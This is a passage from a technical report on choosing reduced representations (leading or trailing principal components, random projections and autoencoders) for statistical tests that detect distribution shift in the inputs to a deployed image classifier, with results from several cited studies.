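The error in each estimated component depends on the gaps between its variance and the others. With 1,000 inputs, two components with variances of 10 and 5 add only 0.002 to each other's error, while two with variances of 10 and 9 add 0.09. In image data the first few variances are usually far apart and the later ones close together, so a fit on new data may give very different trailing components. This matters less if the engineer keeps a whole group of components with similar variances, because mixing components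 within the group leaves the retained subspace unchanged.

Too small a training set causes a worse problem. With 2,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, at least 1,073 components have zero variance in the training data. Their true variance is probably not zero, but PCA cannot rank them from this data. Testing such a component with the training images as the reference sample would almost guarantee a false alarm, because those images all have the same value on it. Even with a separate reference sample, the choice among these components is arbitrary.

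Sensor noise also makes up a smaller share of the variance in a leading component. In the patch, noise with variance 0.01 is negligible next to the brightness variance of 3.61, but it doubles the checkerboard variance. Leading components are therefore less sensitive to noise, which is an advantage for a hospital that does not want an alarm whenever a scanner becomes slightly noisier.

*A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* (Qahtan, Harbi and colleagues, 2015) projects the data with PCA before comparing a reference window with the current one, because estimating a probability density is hard in many dimensions but takes little computation in few. It then applies the Page-Hinkley test to the resulting score. The test raises an alarm when the score departs from its past average by more than a set tolerance for long enough. According to Tveten and Glad, the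 framework uses only the projections along which the data vary most.

Tran, Fan and Shahabi (2019), who built on this framework in *Outlier Detection in Non-stationary Data Streams*, credit Qahtan and colleagues with showing that changes in the mean, variance or correlation of the original variables also appear after PCA. This is true of the full set of components, but not necessarily of the first K. They also report that the framework beat two earlier detectors, one of which used the same kind of change score as Kuncheva and Faithfull. Because the comparison was between whole detectors, its results don't show which components to test. Tran and colleagues keep leading components until they explain 99.9% of the variance. In the four-pixel patch, this rule would keep all four components, including the checkerboard, so it is much safer than a rule that stops at 80% or 90%.

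The number of leading components a monitor needs depends on the test that follows, as Kaleche (2026) found in *How fine a change can moments see?* for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. For newsgroup posts represented by 384 numbers each, PCA needed 160 components to explain 90% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data, was only about 8 when estimated from distances between neighbouring points. Such a gap can arise when data lie near a curved surface, because PCA can only use straight directions to follow the curves.

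Kaleche then created a shift that made the texts less diverse but left their mean and covariance unchanged, and varied the number of leading components. The AUC is the probability that a sample with a change gets a higher score than one without (0.5 is guessing). For one statistic based on the shape of the point cloud, the AUC was 0.51 with 5 components, 0.72 with 9 and 1.00 with 30. A second statistic computed from the same shape information reached 0.97 with 9 components. Kurtosis, a simple measure of how heavy the tails of the data are, did not have this problem at any number of components tested. Poor results with few components may therefore come from the test rather than from PCA. The experiments used only text and no reduction other than PCA.

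### The case for trailing components

Kuncheva and Faithfull began with a hypothesis about changes that have nothing to do with how the data normally vary. They considered two uncorrelated Gaussian components with standard deviations σ₁ > σ₂, and measured how much each one changes by the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫√(p(y)q(y)) dy, between its old density p and its new density q. For a shift of Δ in the mean alone, the distance is Δ²/(8σ²). They proved three propositions:

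1. If the mean moves in a random direction, with every direction equally likely, the trailing component is more likely to show the larger change. The probability is 1 − (2/π)·arctan(σ₂/σ₁), which is 70% when σ₁ is twice σ₂ and 94% when it is ten times σ₂.
2. If the distribution rotates about its centre, the trailing component shows the larger change at every angle that is not a multiple of 90°.
3. If both standard deviations change by the same amount, the trailing component shows the larger change.

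They then experimented on 35 standardised datasets with 4 to 60 features. In each of 50 repetitions per dataset, they drew a reference window of 50 inputs, fitted PCA to it and discarded the components that explained the first 50%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the variance. They compared this window with 100 other windows of 50 inputs, both before and after a simulated fault. For the first kind of fault, they picked a random set of features and shuffled each one's values among the inputs in the window, as if some sensors had begun to give random readings within their usual range. For the second, they shuffled whole columns among the chosen features, as if signals had become mixed up.

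To score the difference between two windows, they grouped one window's inputs into three clusters and averaged the squared Mahalanobis distance, based on the within-cluster covariance, from each input in the other window to its nearest cluster centre. They then swapped the windows, repeated the calculation and used the larger result. Discarding the components that explained the first 90% or 95% of the variance gave a significantly higher AUC than using the raw features.

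Keeping all the components, however, gave a significantly lower AUC than the raw features. Kuncheva and Faithfull suggest that PCA misleads the clustering. This seems unlikely, because keeping all the components only rotates the data, which changes neither the distances that define the clusters nor the distances in the score. The implementation may have affected the results, for example through how it handled nearly singular covariance matrices. Two of the datasets had more features (57 and 60) than a window had inputs, so some of their trailing components had zero variance in the reference window.

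The simulated faults also gave an advantage to trailing components. Shuffling one feature's values within a window breaks its relation to the other features but leaves its own distribution unchanged. Shuffling columns of standardised features also breaks correlations, while leaving all the means near 0 and all the variances near 1. The experiment included no shift like a change in brightness.

The second part of the experiment is more relevant to a deployed model. Kuncheva and Faithfull trained a classifier on each reference window and recorded its accuracy on the other windows, with and without a fault. A useful change score should rise when accuracy falls, so the two should be negatively correlated. When they computed the score from the components that explained the last 5% of the variance, this correlation was significantly stronger than with the raw features on 26 of the 35 datasets for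 shuffled values, and on 32 for shuffled columns. For example, on a dataset of printed capital letters with shuffled columns, the correlation was −0.55 with the raw features and −0.77 with the components. The improvement was most consistent for datasets with several classes of similar size.

A low-variance component can still matter to the model, because PCA ignores the class labels and a classifier may depend on a direction that explains very little of the variance. The experiment shows that a monitor of the trailing components, which hold the last 5% of the variance, can respond to shifts that reduce accuracy. It does not prove that the faults harmed the classifier through those components, because the same shuffles also changed the leading ones.

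### What happens when the original variables change?

Tveten objected that the propositions of Kuncheva and Faithfull describe changes in the components, while a monitor is meant to detect changes in the original variables. If the standard deviations of two components grow by the same amount, the smaller one grows more relative to its old value. But we can't infer from this which faults in the sensors or pixels would have this effect.

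Tveten therefore started from two standardised variables with correlation ρ and traced each change through PCA. For positive ρ, the leading component is their sum divided by √2, with variance 1 + ρ, and the trailing component is their difference divided by √2, with variance 1 − ρ. Tveten measured sensitivity by the Hellinger distance, whose square runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by m and whose standard deviations are s and t, the squared distance is

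$$H^2 = 1-\left(\frac{2st}{s^2+t^2}\right)^{1/2} e^{-m^2/(4s^2+4t^2)}.$$

If only the mean of a component moves, by m, this becomes 1 − exp(−m²/(8λ)), where λ is the component's variance. Take ρ = 0.9, so that the variances are 1.9 and 0.1. If one variable's mean rises by 1, each component moves by 1/√2. The squared distance is 1 − exp(−0.5/15.2) ≈ 0.03 on the leading component and 1 − exp(−0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.46 on the trailing one. If both means rise by 1, the leading component moves by √2 and the trailing one stays where it was, which gives 1 − exp(−2/15.2) ≈ 0.12 and 0. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

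| Change in the original variables | Leading component | Trailing component |
|---|---|---|
| One mean rises by 1 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Both means rise by 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| One mean rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation doubles | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Both standard deviations double | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One standard deviation falls by a quarter | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

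Tveten's propositions cover the general case. When the means move by μ₁ and μ₂, the trailing component is more sensitive if

$$(1+\rho)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 > (1-\rho)(\mu_1+\mu_2)^2.$$

Suppose two correlated variables have equal variance, and the shift in each principal component is measured in that component's standard deviations. If only one variable's mean moves, the second component always has the larger shift. At a correlation of 0.9, the first component has the larger shift only if both means move in the same direction and the smaller move is at least about 63% of the larger.

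The trailing component is always more sensitive to an increase in a single variance, while the leading component is usually more sensitive to a decrease. The trailing component is more sensitive to a decrease only if the correlation is above about 0.87 and the decrease is large; at a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation has to fall below 49% of its old value. If both standard deviations change by the same factor, the two components are equally sensitive, whatever the correlation. The trailing component is more sensitive to a change in the correlation, unless the correlation reverses its sign and becomes stronger.

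For higher dimensions, Tveten ran simulations with 20 and 100 variables. They used 1,000 random correlation matrices and, for each, 1,000 sets of changes in the mean, standard deviation and correlations. The changes affected anywhere from two variables to all of them. On average, the trailing components were more sensitive to every type of change, regardless of how many variables it affected. But the results varied widely, and the best component depended on the correlation matrix and the change.

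The random matrices also differ from images in having roughly equal numbers of positive and negative correlations, so moving all the means by the same amount has no special connection to the leading component. Pixels in a photograph are mostly positively correlated, and a uniform change in brightness lies close to the leading component. Tveten's average over random matrices is therefore a poor guide to exposure changes in photographs, and the two-variable result is a better one.

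### Choosing components by their sensitivity

Tveten and Glad turned this analysis into tailored PCA, a method for choosing components. The engineer describes the changes of interest as a probability distribution, for example equal chances of a change in means, standard deviations or correlations, affecting at most half of the variables. A program then draws many changes from this distribution, calculates how far each change moves each component, and counts how often each component is the most sensitive. It selects components in order of their counts, highest first, until they account for a chosen share of the draws, such as 90%.

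They tested it on streams of Gaussian data with 100 variables, fitting PCA to 200 observations and allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps. They compared it with using the highest-variance components, the lowest-variance components, and a method that monitors the mean and variance of each raw variable. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm, using each method's best setting.

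| Correlations | Change | Leading | Trailing | Tailored | Raw variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Means | 27.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| High | Variances | 198.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| High | Correlations | 50.2 | 10.8 | 22.4 | cannot detect |
| Low | Means | 20.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |
| Low | Variances | 184.3 | 158.8 | 154.8 | 8.3 |
| Low | Correlations | 30.0 | 28.5 | 52.3 | cannot detect |

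When correlations were high, the two least varying components were enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in just 2 of the 100 variables within two or three steps. When correlations were low, the least varying components had almost no advantage, and every form of PCA detected changes in variance far more slowly than monitoring the raw variables did. Decreases in variance were easier to detect in the leading components. Tailoring the choice of components did not make detection faster than taking the least varying ones, but it meant the engineer did not have to guess how many to take.

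The methods differed more on simulated data from a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with 52 variables and 20 types of fault. Tveten and Glad combined each observation with the five before it, which gave 312 numbers, and kept about 20 components. The least varying components detected 11 of the faults sooner than the most varying ones did, and the most varying ones detected the other 9 sooner. That comparison makes the most varying components look better than they were, because they raised a false alarm in 15.6% of runs when the target was 1%. These components changed slowly over time, which the method for setting the threshold did not fully allow for. Among the methods that met the target, a version of tailored PCA was the fastest for every fault. It detected one fault in about 10 steps, while the least varying components took 758 of a possible 800. Always picking the least varying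 components can therefore be a poor rule too.

### Several kinds of normal

Trailing components are most useful when some combination of inputs is nearly constant in normal data. Mixing different kinds of normal data can leave no such combination. Suppose two variables have a correlation of 0.9 during the day and −0.9 at night. Their difference hardly varies during the day, and their sum hardly varies at night. In the pooled data, the correlation is zero and both combinations have the same variance, so there is no low-variance component left to monitor.

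Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2023), in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity*, extended Tveten's simulations to systems that move between three or seven normal states. They compared a monitor that is given the current state with one that is given only the average of all the states. For the second monitor, they counted only the part of a change that exceeded the differences the normal states produce. Using the current state improved detection for every component, and generally most for the trailing ones. When there were seven states that varied on a common pattern, the second monitor could not detect a change in correlations.

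Bette and colleagues also analysed traffic counts from 35 detectors on the motorway around Cologne. They split the day into five periods and tried to detect a Sunday and the start of the summer holidays as departures from normal working days. Splitting the day made detection much easier overall. But they could not confirm from these data that changes are easier to detect in trailing components, and they conclude that the trend holds only on average over many systems.

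Similarly, a hospital with several types of scanner can fit a separate PCA and keep a separate reference sample for each type, if it knows which scanner took each image. If it pools the reference images instead, the trailing components describe only what all the scanners have in common, and a fault in one scanner may fall within the normal differences between the others.

### Which components suit which shift?

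Leading components are better for detecting shifts that move many correlated variables in the same direction, such as a change in exposure. They also work at least as well as trailing components when all deviations from the mean grow or shrink by the same factor, as in a change of contrast. Leading components are often easier to estimate, too. Trailing components are better for detecting shifts that affect only a few variables, add noise, blur fine detail or break correlations, but only if the reference data are strongly correlated and there are enough training examples to estimate these components. When correlations are weak, the choice matters less, and tests on the raw variables may do better than either.

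It is unclear how far the case for trailing components extends to whole photographs. None of this evidence comes from tests on thousands of pixel values, and Kuncheva and Faithfull left open whether their approach would work for very high-dimensional data such as brain scans. They also asked whether some middle components might be both important and sensitive to change. An image with 3,072 pixel values has thousands of trailing components, and the last 32 may reflect little more than sensor noise and rounding. A test on those 32 could flag a new file format but miss a blur that affects earlier components.

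An engineer who expects both kinds of shift can test, for example, 16 leading components and 16 with much lower variance. With KS tests, the Bonferroni threshold is the same as for 32 leading components. Bette and colleagues mention an earlier method that combined leading and low-variance components to detect unusual inputs. Another option is to test a single statistic for the whole residual.

Tveten and Glad's approach also adapts easily to images. The engineer can darken, blur or add noise to spare reference images instead of drawing changes from a formula, then measure how much each component responds and keep those that respond most to the changes the monitor needs to detect. The final test should use other images so that the choice of components does not affect its false-alarm rate.

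## What does a random projection preserve?

Choosing principal components means guessing which directions a shift will take. A random projection avoids this guess by drawing its K directions at random, without using the data. It keeps part of almost every mean shift, but that part is often very small. With equal noise in every direction, 32 random combinations of 3,072 pixel values keep about 1% of the signal.

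The reduction multiplies each input x by a matrix R with K rows and D columns, so each output is a weighted sum of the input values. A dense Gaussian projection draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/K. A sparse random projection draws most weights as exactly zero:

$$R_{ij} = \begin{cases} +\sqrt{s/K} & \text{with probability } 1/(2s) \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - 1/s \\ -\sqrt{s/K} & \text{with probability } 1/(2s) \end{cases}$$

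The expected share of non-zero weights, 1/s, is called the density. *sklearn.random_projection.SparseRandomProjection*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives 1/3 as the density that reproduces Dimitris Achlioptas's earlier scheme. The library's default is 1/√D, which scikit-learn's *Random Projection* page attributes to a recommendation by Ping Li and colleagues. For a CIFAR-10 image, D = 3,072, so s ≈ 55. Each output then combines about 55 of the 3,072 values, on average half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign.

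Rabanser and colleagues give the same rule with v in place of s, but set v = 1/√D. This must be a misprint, because it would make the probability of a positive weight √D/2, or about 28. They almost certainly meant v = √D, which makes 1/√D the density.

Sparse weights save memory and time when the input is very large. An example in scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections* reduces documents with 130,107 word features to 300 numbers each. The sparse projection matrix takes up 1.3 megabytes, while a dense one would need about 312. Sparse weights would save little in a monitor for CIFAR-10, where a dense matrix with 32 rows has 98,304 weights and takes up less than a megabyte.

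### Distances between points

Both rules give every weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/K, so the squared length of Rx equals the squared length of x on average. The same is true of the squared distance between two inputs, since R can be applied to their difference. Any single draw of R will change the distance somewhat. With Gaussian weights, the ratio of the new squared distance to the old has a standard deviation of √(2/K), which is 0.25 for K = 32.

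The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is about keeping this error small for all pairs of points at once. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2025), in *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions*, give a version for random matrices. For n points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, it requires

$$K > \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

With at least this many outputs, a random matrix has at least a 1/n chance of keeping every squared distance within a fraction ε of its original value. An engineer may therefore have to draw several matrices to find one that does.

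For 1,000 images and a tolerance of 10%, the formula requires about 5,900 output dimensions, nearly twice the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Even a tolerance close to 100% requires 166. With K = 32, the formula gives a guarantee for at most three points, so the lemma can't justify the usual choice of 32 dimensions. Similarly, according to the scikit-learn example, random projection makes no sense for images of digits with only 64 pixels.

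The bound is conservative because it must hold for any data. Even a tighter bound would not show whether a test can detect a shift, because a shift can change the distances between points by much less than the tolerance.

### Why most of the signal disappears

A random projection roughly preserves the length of a mean shift, but it also preserves the length of the noise, which now has to fit into far fewer dimensions. Suppose each of the D inputs has independent noise with variance 1. Their combined noise has an average squared length of D both before and after the projection. The projection spreads this over K coordinates instead of D, which raises the variance in each from 1 to D/K. Since the squared shift stays about the same, the projection retains about K/D of the full signal.

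Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean*, prove a more general result for Gaussian weights. Let δ be the mean shift, and let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest variances of the data along any direction. For any constants b₁ < 1 < b₂, the probability that

$$b_1\,\frac{K}{D}\,\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}} \;\le\; S_R \;\le\; b_2\,\frac{K}{D}\,\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

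approaches 1 as K and D grow, where S_R is the retained signal. When all the variances are equal, the two bounds nearly meet, and the retained fraction is K/D. When the largest variance is thousands of times the smallest, as it can be for photographs, the bounds are too far apart to be of much use.

By the earlier formula for the sum-of-squares test, keeping K/D of the signal multiplies detectability by √(K/D), which is about a tenth for D = 3,072 and K = 32. In the earlier example with a full signal of 0.2, the test on all 3,072 dimensions needs about 2,000 inputs in each sample to reach 80% power, and about 24,000 after a random projection to 32 dimensions.

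With equal noise in every direction, a Gaussian random projection keeps between about 0.6% and 1.6% of any given shift in 95% of draws. This protects against losing a shift completely, but the projection almost never keeps most of one. If shifts were equally likely in every direction, principal components would keep no more of a shift on average than a random projection, but they may keep all of one shift and none of another.

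### Almost every direction shows some difference

Mean shifts are not the only shifts that random directions can reveal. The Cramér–Wold theorem states that a distribution is fully determined by its projections onto all possible lines. Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford strengthened it in 2007. They showed that if two distributions differ, their projections onto a randomly chosen line also differ, with probability 1. Fraiman and colleagues state the condition that the theorem needs. Let m_n be the average of ‖x‖ⁿ under the reference distribution. Every m_n must be finite, and

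$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} m_n^{-1/n} = \infty.$$

This is Carleman's condition, which limits how fast the averages may grow and so rules out very heavy tails. Pixel values always satisfy it. If they lie between 0 and 1, no image is longer than √D, so every term of the sum is at least 1/√D and the sum is infinite. Gaussian data satisfy it too. Lognormal data, often used to model incomes and insurance claims, fail it because their terms shrink exponentially and have a finite sum. The condition applies only to the reference distribution, so the engineer needs to know nothing about the tails of the shifted data.

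The proof shows why the theorem needs this condition:

1. Suppose P and Q have the same projections along a set of directions that a random draw has a positive chance of hitting. Along each such direction h, the average of (h·x)ᵏ is then the same under P and Q for every power k.
2. For a fixed k, this average is a polynomial in the coordinates of h. If two polynomials agree on a set with positive volume, they agree everywhere, so the averages match along all directions.
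3. Carleman's condition ensures that these averages determine the distribution of each projection. P and Q therefore have the same projection along every direction.
4. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, P = Q.

Step 3 can fail for heavy-tailed data, because different distributions can have the same average for every power. *Estimating axial symmetry using random projections* (2025) uses the condition for the same purpose in a proof about symmetric distributions, and notes that the result can fail without the condition.

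The theorem guarantees a difference but not its size, so it does not guarantee power at any given sample size. Suppose the mean of one of 3,072 independent pixels, each with variance 1, shifts by 1. A test on that pixel needs about 16 inputs in each sample to reach 80% power. Along a typical random direction, the shift is about 0.018 standard deviations, so a test needs about 48,000 inputs in each sample to reach the same power.

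The theorem also assumes that the two distributions are fixed before the direction is drawn. Once an engineer has drawn the matrix, it always misses some shifts. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, describe constructions in which a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian distribution have identical projections onto any finite set of subspaces chosen in advance, even subspaces with just one dimension fewer than the data. For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussians, they proved that projections onto a finite set of lines can be enough to distinguish two of them, but the set must contain at least (D² + D)/2 lines, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images.

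The theorem also does not cover sparse random projections. "Almost every direction" refers to directions drawn from a continuous distribution, such as those with Gaussian weights. Sparse weights take only three values, so they can produce only a finite number of directions, all of which could be exceptions.

### Why correlated data can favour random projection

Lopes and colleagues studied a procedure that draws one Gaussian matrix and applies Hotelling's T² test to the K outputs. Their power formula also suggests how to choose K when both samples together have N inputs. A larger K retains more signal, roughly in proportion to K, but also loses more power to covariance estimation. Detectability is therefore proportional to √(K(1 − K/N)), which is largest at K = N/2.

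By this rule, a monitor with 500 reference and 500 recent images should use 500 random combinations instead of 32, which would multiply detectability by about 2.8. If the noise is equal and uncorrelated across values, detectability would still be less than a third of what a sum-of-squares test on all 3,072 values achieves, so random projection is a poor choice for such data.

It does better on correlated data because Hotelling's test accounts for the covariance of the outputs. Suppose ten directions in the input space have a variance of 3,000 each and the other 3,062 have a variance of 1. The ten account for about 91% of the total variance and add noise to every random output. But 32 outputs can be combined in 22 independent ways that cancel the noise from all ten directions, and Hotelling's test can find these combinations from its estimate of the covariance. Most of a shift in a random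 direction falls outside the ten noisy directions, so cancelling their noise leaves much of the shift that reached the outputs.

In this example the test still keeps only about 0.7% of the signal, so its advantage comes from how badly the alternatives do. 1,000 inputs are too few to estimate the covariance of all 3,072 variables, so tests on the raw data have to ignore most or all of that covariance. One of them, which adds up the squared differences between the raw means, has about a twelfth of the detectability of Hotelling's test on 32 random outputs, because noise from the ten directions dominates the sum.

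Lopes and colleagues express this through an effective dimension, tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖²_F, the square of the sum of the variances along the principal components divided by the sum of their squares. It equals D if all the variances are equal and is close to 1 if one of them dominates. In the example it is about 12. They prove that their test with K = N/2 beats this type of raw-data test if N is large enough compared with the effective dimension.

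They checked this in simulations with 50 inputs per sample, 200 variables per input and shifts in random directions. In all three settings with correlated variables, their test gave the best trade-off between detections and false alarms, ahead of the MMD test and several others. In both settings with independent variables, a test that divides each squared difference by that variable's variance did better.

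The advantage is not guaranteed when there are few inputs. Lopes and colleagues assumed that the full signal shrinks to zero as the sample grows, which is a standard assumption for comparing tests. Ouyang and colleagues point out that under this assumption, the power of a single projection falls to the false-alarm rate if N grows no faster than D^(2/3) and the variances stay within fixed limits. A test that beats another in theory may therefore still have almost no power in practice.

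### What single-coordinate tests lose

A test on a single output, such as the KS tests Rabanser and colleagues used, cannot combine outputs to cancel noise the way Hotelling's test does. This table gives the share of the full signal available to each approach when the mean shifts in a random direction.

| Noise in the 3,072 input directions | One random output | All 32 outputs, tested jointly |
|---|---|---|
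| Equal variance in every direction | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Variance 3,000 in ten directions, 1 in the rest | 0.003% | 0.7% |

The ten noisy directions reduce the signal by less than a third in the joint test, but by about 90% in a test on one output. Images are closer to the second row. In CIFAR-10, 32 principal components explain roughly 80% of the variance, so on average they also supply about 80% of the variance in each random output, and a fine-grained shift has to be detected against that variance.

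Rescaling each output to a variance of 1 does not help, because all the outputs contain the same mixture of strong and weak directions. A better remedy is to run PCA on the 32 outputs, using separate reference data, and then test the resulting coordinates. The low-variance coordinates are combinations of outputs in which the dominant noise cancels. For an MMD test, the new coordinates also need rescaling, as after ordinary PCA.

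### Input values with no weight at all

A sparse projection can miss a small shift entirely. At density 1/√D, the probability that a given input value has zero weight in all K outputs is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\right)^{K}.$$

The percentages here are this report's own calculations from that formula. For CIFAR-10 with K = 32, each value has about a 56% chance of having no effect on the reduced data, so on average about 1,700 of the 3,072 values have none. For MNIST the chance is 31%, or about 245 of the 784 pixels. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has three colour values, and the chance that none of them affects the reduced data is about 17%.

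If only one of these ignored values changes, the shift is undetectable. A change in a value with some weight is only slightly easier to detect, because the value usually appears in only one output, together with about 54 others. If all of them have equal and independent noise, that output keeps about 1/55 of the signal. The average share retained across ignored and included values is again 1%.

More generally, sparse weights preserve the length of a shift less reliably if the shift is concentrated in a few variables. For a difference d between two points, the ratio of the new squared length to the old has a variance of

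$$\frac{1}{K}\left(2 + (s-3)\,\frac{\sum_j d_j^4}{\left(\sum_j d_j^2\right)^2}\right).$$

The standard deviation is 25% if the difference is spread evenly over 3,072 values, the same as with Gaussian weights, but 130% if the difference lies in a single value. This may explain why the distance ratios varied so much in the scikit-learn example with documents, because two documents often differ mainly in a few dozen words. With 300 outputs, those ratios had a standard deviation of 16%, about twice what Gaussian weights would give.

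Ignored values matter only for shifts that change very few values. A marker that covers 4 × 4 colour pixels changes 48 values, and the chance that a sparse projection ignores all of them is less than one in a billion. Still, there is little reason to accept the risk for images of this size. With a density of 1/3, the chance of ignoring a given value in all 32 outputs is about 2 in a million, and with Gaussian weights it is zero.

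### Changes in the shape of a distribution

The outputs of a random projection tend to be nearly Gaussian, even if the inputs are not. Each output is a weighted sum of many input values, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian as long as no term dominates. The details of each term's distribution average out, leaving mainly the mean and variance of the sum.

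Hotelling's test has an exact false-alarm rate only for Gaussian data, and Lopes and colleagues expected projection to make that rate more reliable on other data. They checked this with 504 comparisons of gene-expression data between groups of patients with the same type of cancer. At a threshold of 0.01, their test raised a false alarm in 0.8% of comparisons, compared with 3% for the test that divides by each variable's variance.

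The same averaging can hide changes from a shift monitor. Suppose the noise in every pixel changes from Gaussian to uniform, with the same mean and variance and no correlation between pixels. On a single pixel, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.057. KS tests on all 3,072 pixels could detect this with around 3,600 images in each sample. In a sum of 55 pixels, the gap shrinks to about 0.0005, and KS tests on 32 such sums would need tens of millions of images. With dense Gaussian weights, the gap would be smaller still.

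The pixels of real photographs are correlated, which makes the averaging less complete. If a few components supply most of the variance in an output, the shape of their distributions will be visible in that output. For example, if a hospital begins to use two exposure settings instead of one, the brightness of its images may have two peaks, which could remain visible in the random outputs. Tails can also survive if they come from something that affects a whole image at once. When contrast varies widely between images, for example, all the pixels of a high-contrast image are far from their averages, so their weighted sum tends to be far from its average too. Random projections are therefore worst at detecting changes in shape that occur separately in many pixels.

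### Combining several projections

The result of a test on one random projection depends partly on the matrix drawn. Drawing new matrices until one gives an alarm would produce far too many false alarms. A valid alternative is to fix the number of projections beforehand and combine their p-values. These p-values are dependent because they come from the same two samples, so earlier methods often needed permutations or other simulations to set a threshold.

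Ouyang and colleagues avoid this with a method called the Cauchy combination. They draw B = 50 Gaussian matrices, apply Hotelling's test after each, and average the p-values on a transformed scale:

$$T = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \tan\!\big(\pi(0.5 - p_b)\big).$$

The transformation turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and a p-value of 0.001 into about 318. If there is no shift, each transformed value has a standard Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that a large average almost always comes from one very large value, so dependence between the p-values matters less. The test raises an alarm at the 5% level if T is at least 6.31.

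A single p-value of 0.001 among 49 values of 0.5 gives T ≈ 6.37, just enough for an alarm. The Bonferroni correction for 50 tests has the same threshold, 0.001. Unlike Bonferroni, the Cauchy method also raises an alarm if all 50 p-values are 0.05. One drawback is that a p-value very close to 1 becomes a large negative number and can cancel a very small one.

The 6.31 threshold is an approximation. Ouyang and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, it becomes accurate when the false-alarm rate is very small and the number of variables is very large. In their simulations with Gaussian data and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate was between 4.5% and 6.6% for 1,000 or 2,000 variables. With 100 or 200 variables it was often higher and reached 8.7%. They say the test keeps to its target in all these settings, but each setting had 2,000 runs, so 8.7% is too far above 5% to be due to chance.

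They also compared gene-expression data on 2,905 variables from breast cancer patients with good and poor outcomes. They drew 1,000 random subsets of the patients and counted how often each test found a difference at the 5% level. The last column gives the results for the raw-data test that sums squared differences between means.

| Patients in each group | One projection | 50 projections combined | No projection |
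|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 15 | 21.6% | 55.0% | 54.6% |
| 50 and 30 | 62.2% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Combining projections worked much better than using only one, but no better than a simple test on the raw data. In the simulations, the combined test did best with small samples of strongly correlated variables when a fifth of the variables shifted. When correlations were weak, tests without projection were highly competitive.

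Fraiman and colleagues say that the number of projections a monitor needs is an open question in many applications. The theory behind the Cauchy threshold assumes Gaussian data and Hotelling's test. An engineer who uses KS or MMD tests instead can calibrate the combination with a permutation test, which requires recalculating T for every shuffle with the same matrices. A weekly monitor can also draw a new matrix each time, so a shift in pixels that one week's matrix gives no weight to may get some weight the next week.

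Even 50 projections spread a shift in a few variables thinly over many outputs. For such shifts, Ouyang and colleagues add a check on the raw variables. It divides each variable's mean difference by its standard error and, if the largest result exceeds a threshold, adds √(N − 2) to T. With 100 inputs in total, this adds 9.9, which is usually enough to trigger an alarm on its own. The check clearly improved power in simulations where 5 of 1,000 variables shifted, but it caused many false alarms in small samples. The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' results for 1,000 strongly correlated Gaussian variables without any shift.

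| Inputs in each sample | Raw-variable check triggered | False alarms without the check | False alarms with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38.2% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

A monitor can cover small shifts without this problem by running KS tests on the raw pixels alongside the test on the random projections. Each part then gets half of the 5% allowance for false alarms, as in a Bonferroni correction for two tests. By the approximate KS formula, the pixel tests then need only about 6% more data to detect the same gap.

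## What does a trained autoencoder keep that PCA does not?

PCA and random projections compute weighted sums of the input values. An autoencoder uses neural networks instead, so it can represent curved patterns in the data. It can sometimes describe inputs with far fewer numbers than PCA needs, but working out which shifts it discards is harder.

The encoder f turns an input x into a code z = f(x) of K numbers, and the decoder g turns the code into a reconstruction of x. Training on n normal inputs minimises the average squared reconstruction error:

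$$L(f, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2.$$

Because K is much smaller than D, the encoder can't copy the whole input into the code. Training gradually adjusts the weights of both networks until the code contains the information the decoder needs to rebuild typical inputs.

After training, the engineer freezes the encoder, sets the decoder aside and runs KS or MMD tests on the codes. Rabanser and colleagues' encoder had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and one fully connected layer that produced the 32 numbers in each code.

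### Linear autoencoders and PCA

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, an autoencoder trained to minimum error keeps the same information as PCA. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) studied a linear encoder B with K outputs and a linear decoder A, on centred data whose principal components have distinct, positive variances. They proved that at the minimum error, the reconstruction ABx is the projection of x onto the K leading components. Every other set of K components gives a saddle point, where some small change in the weights reduces the error.

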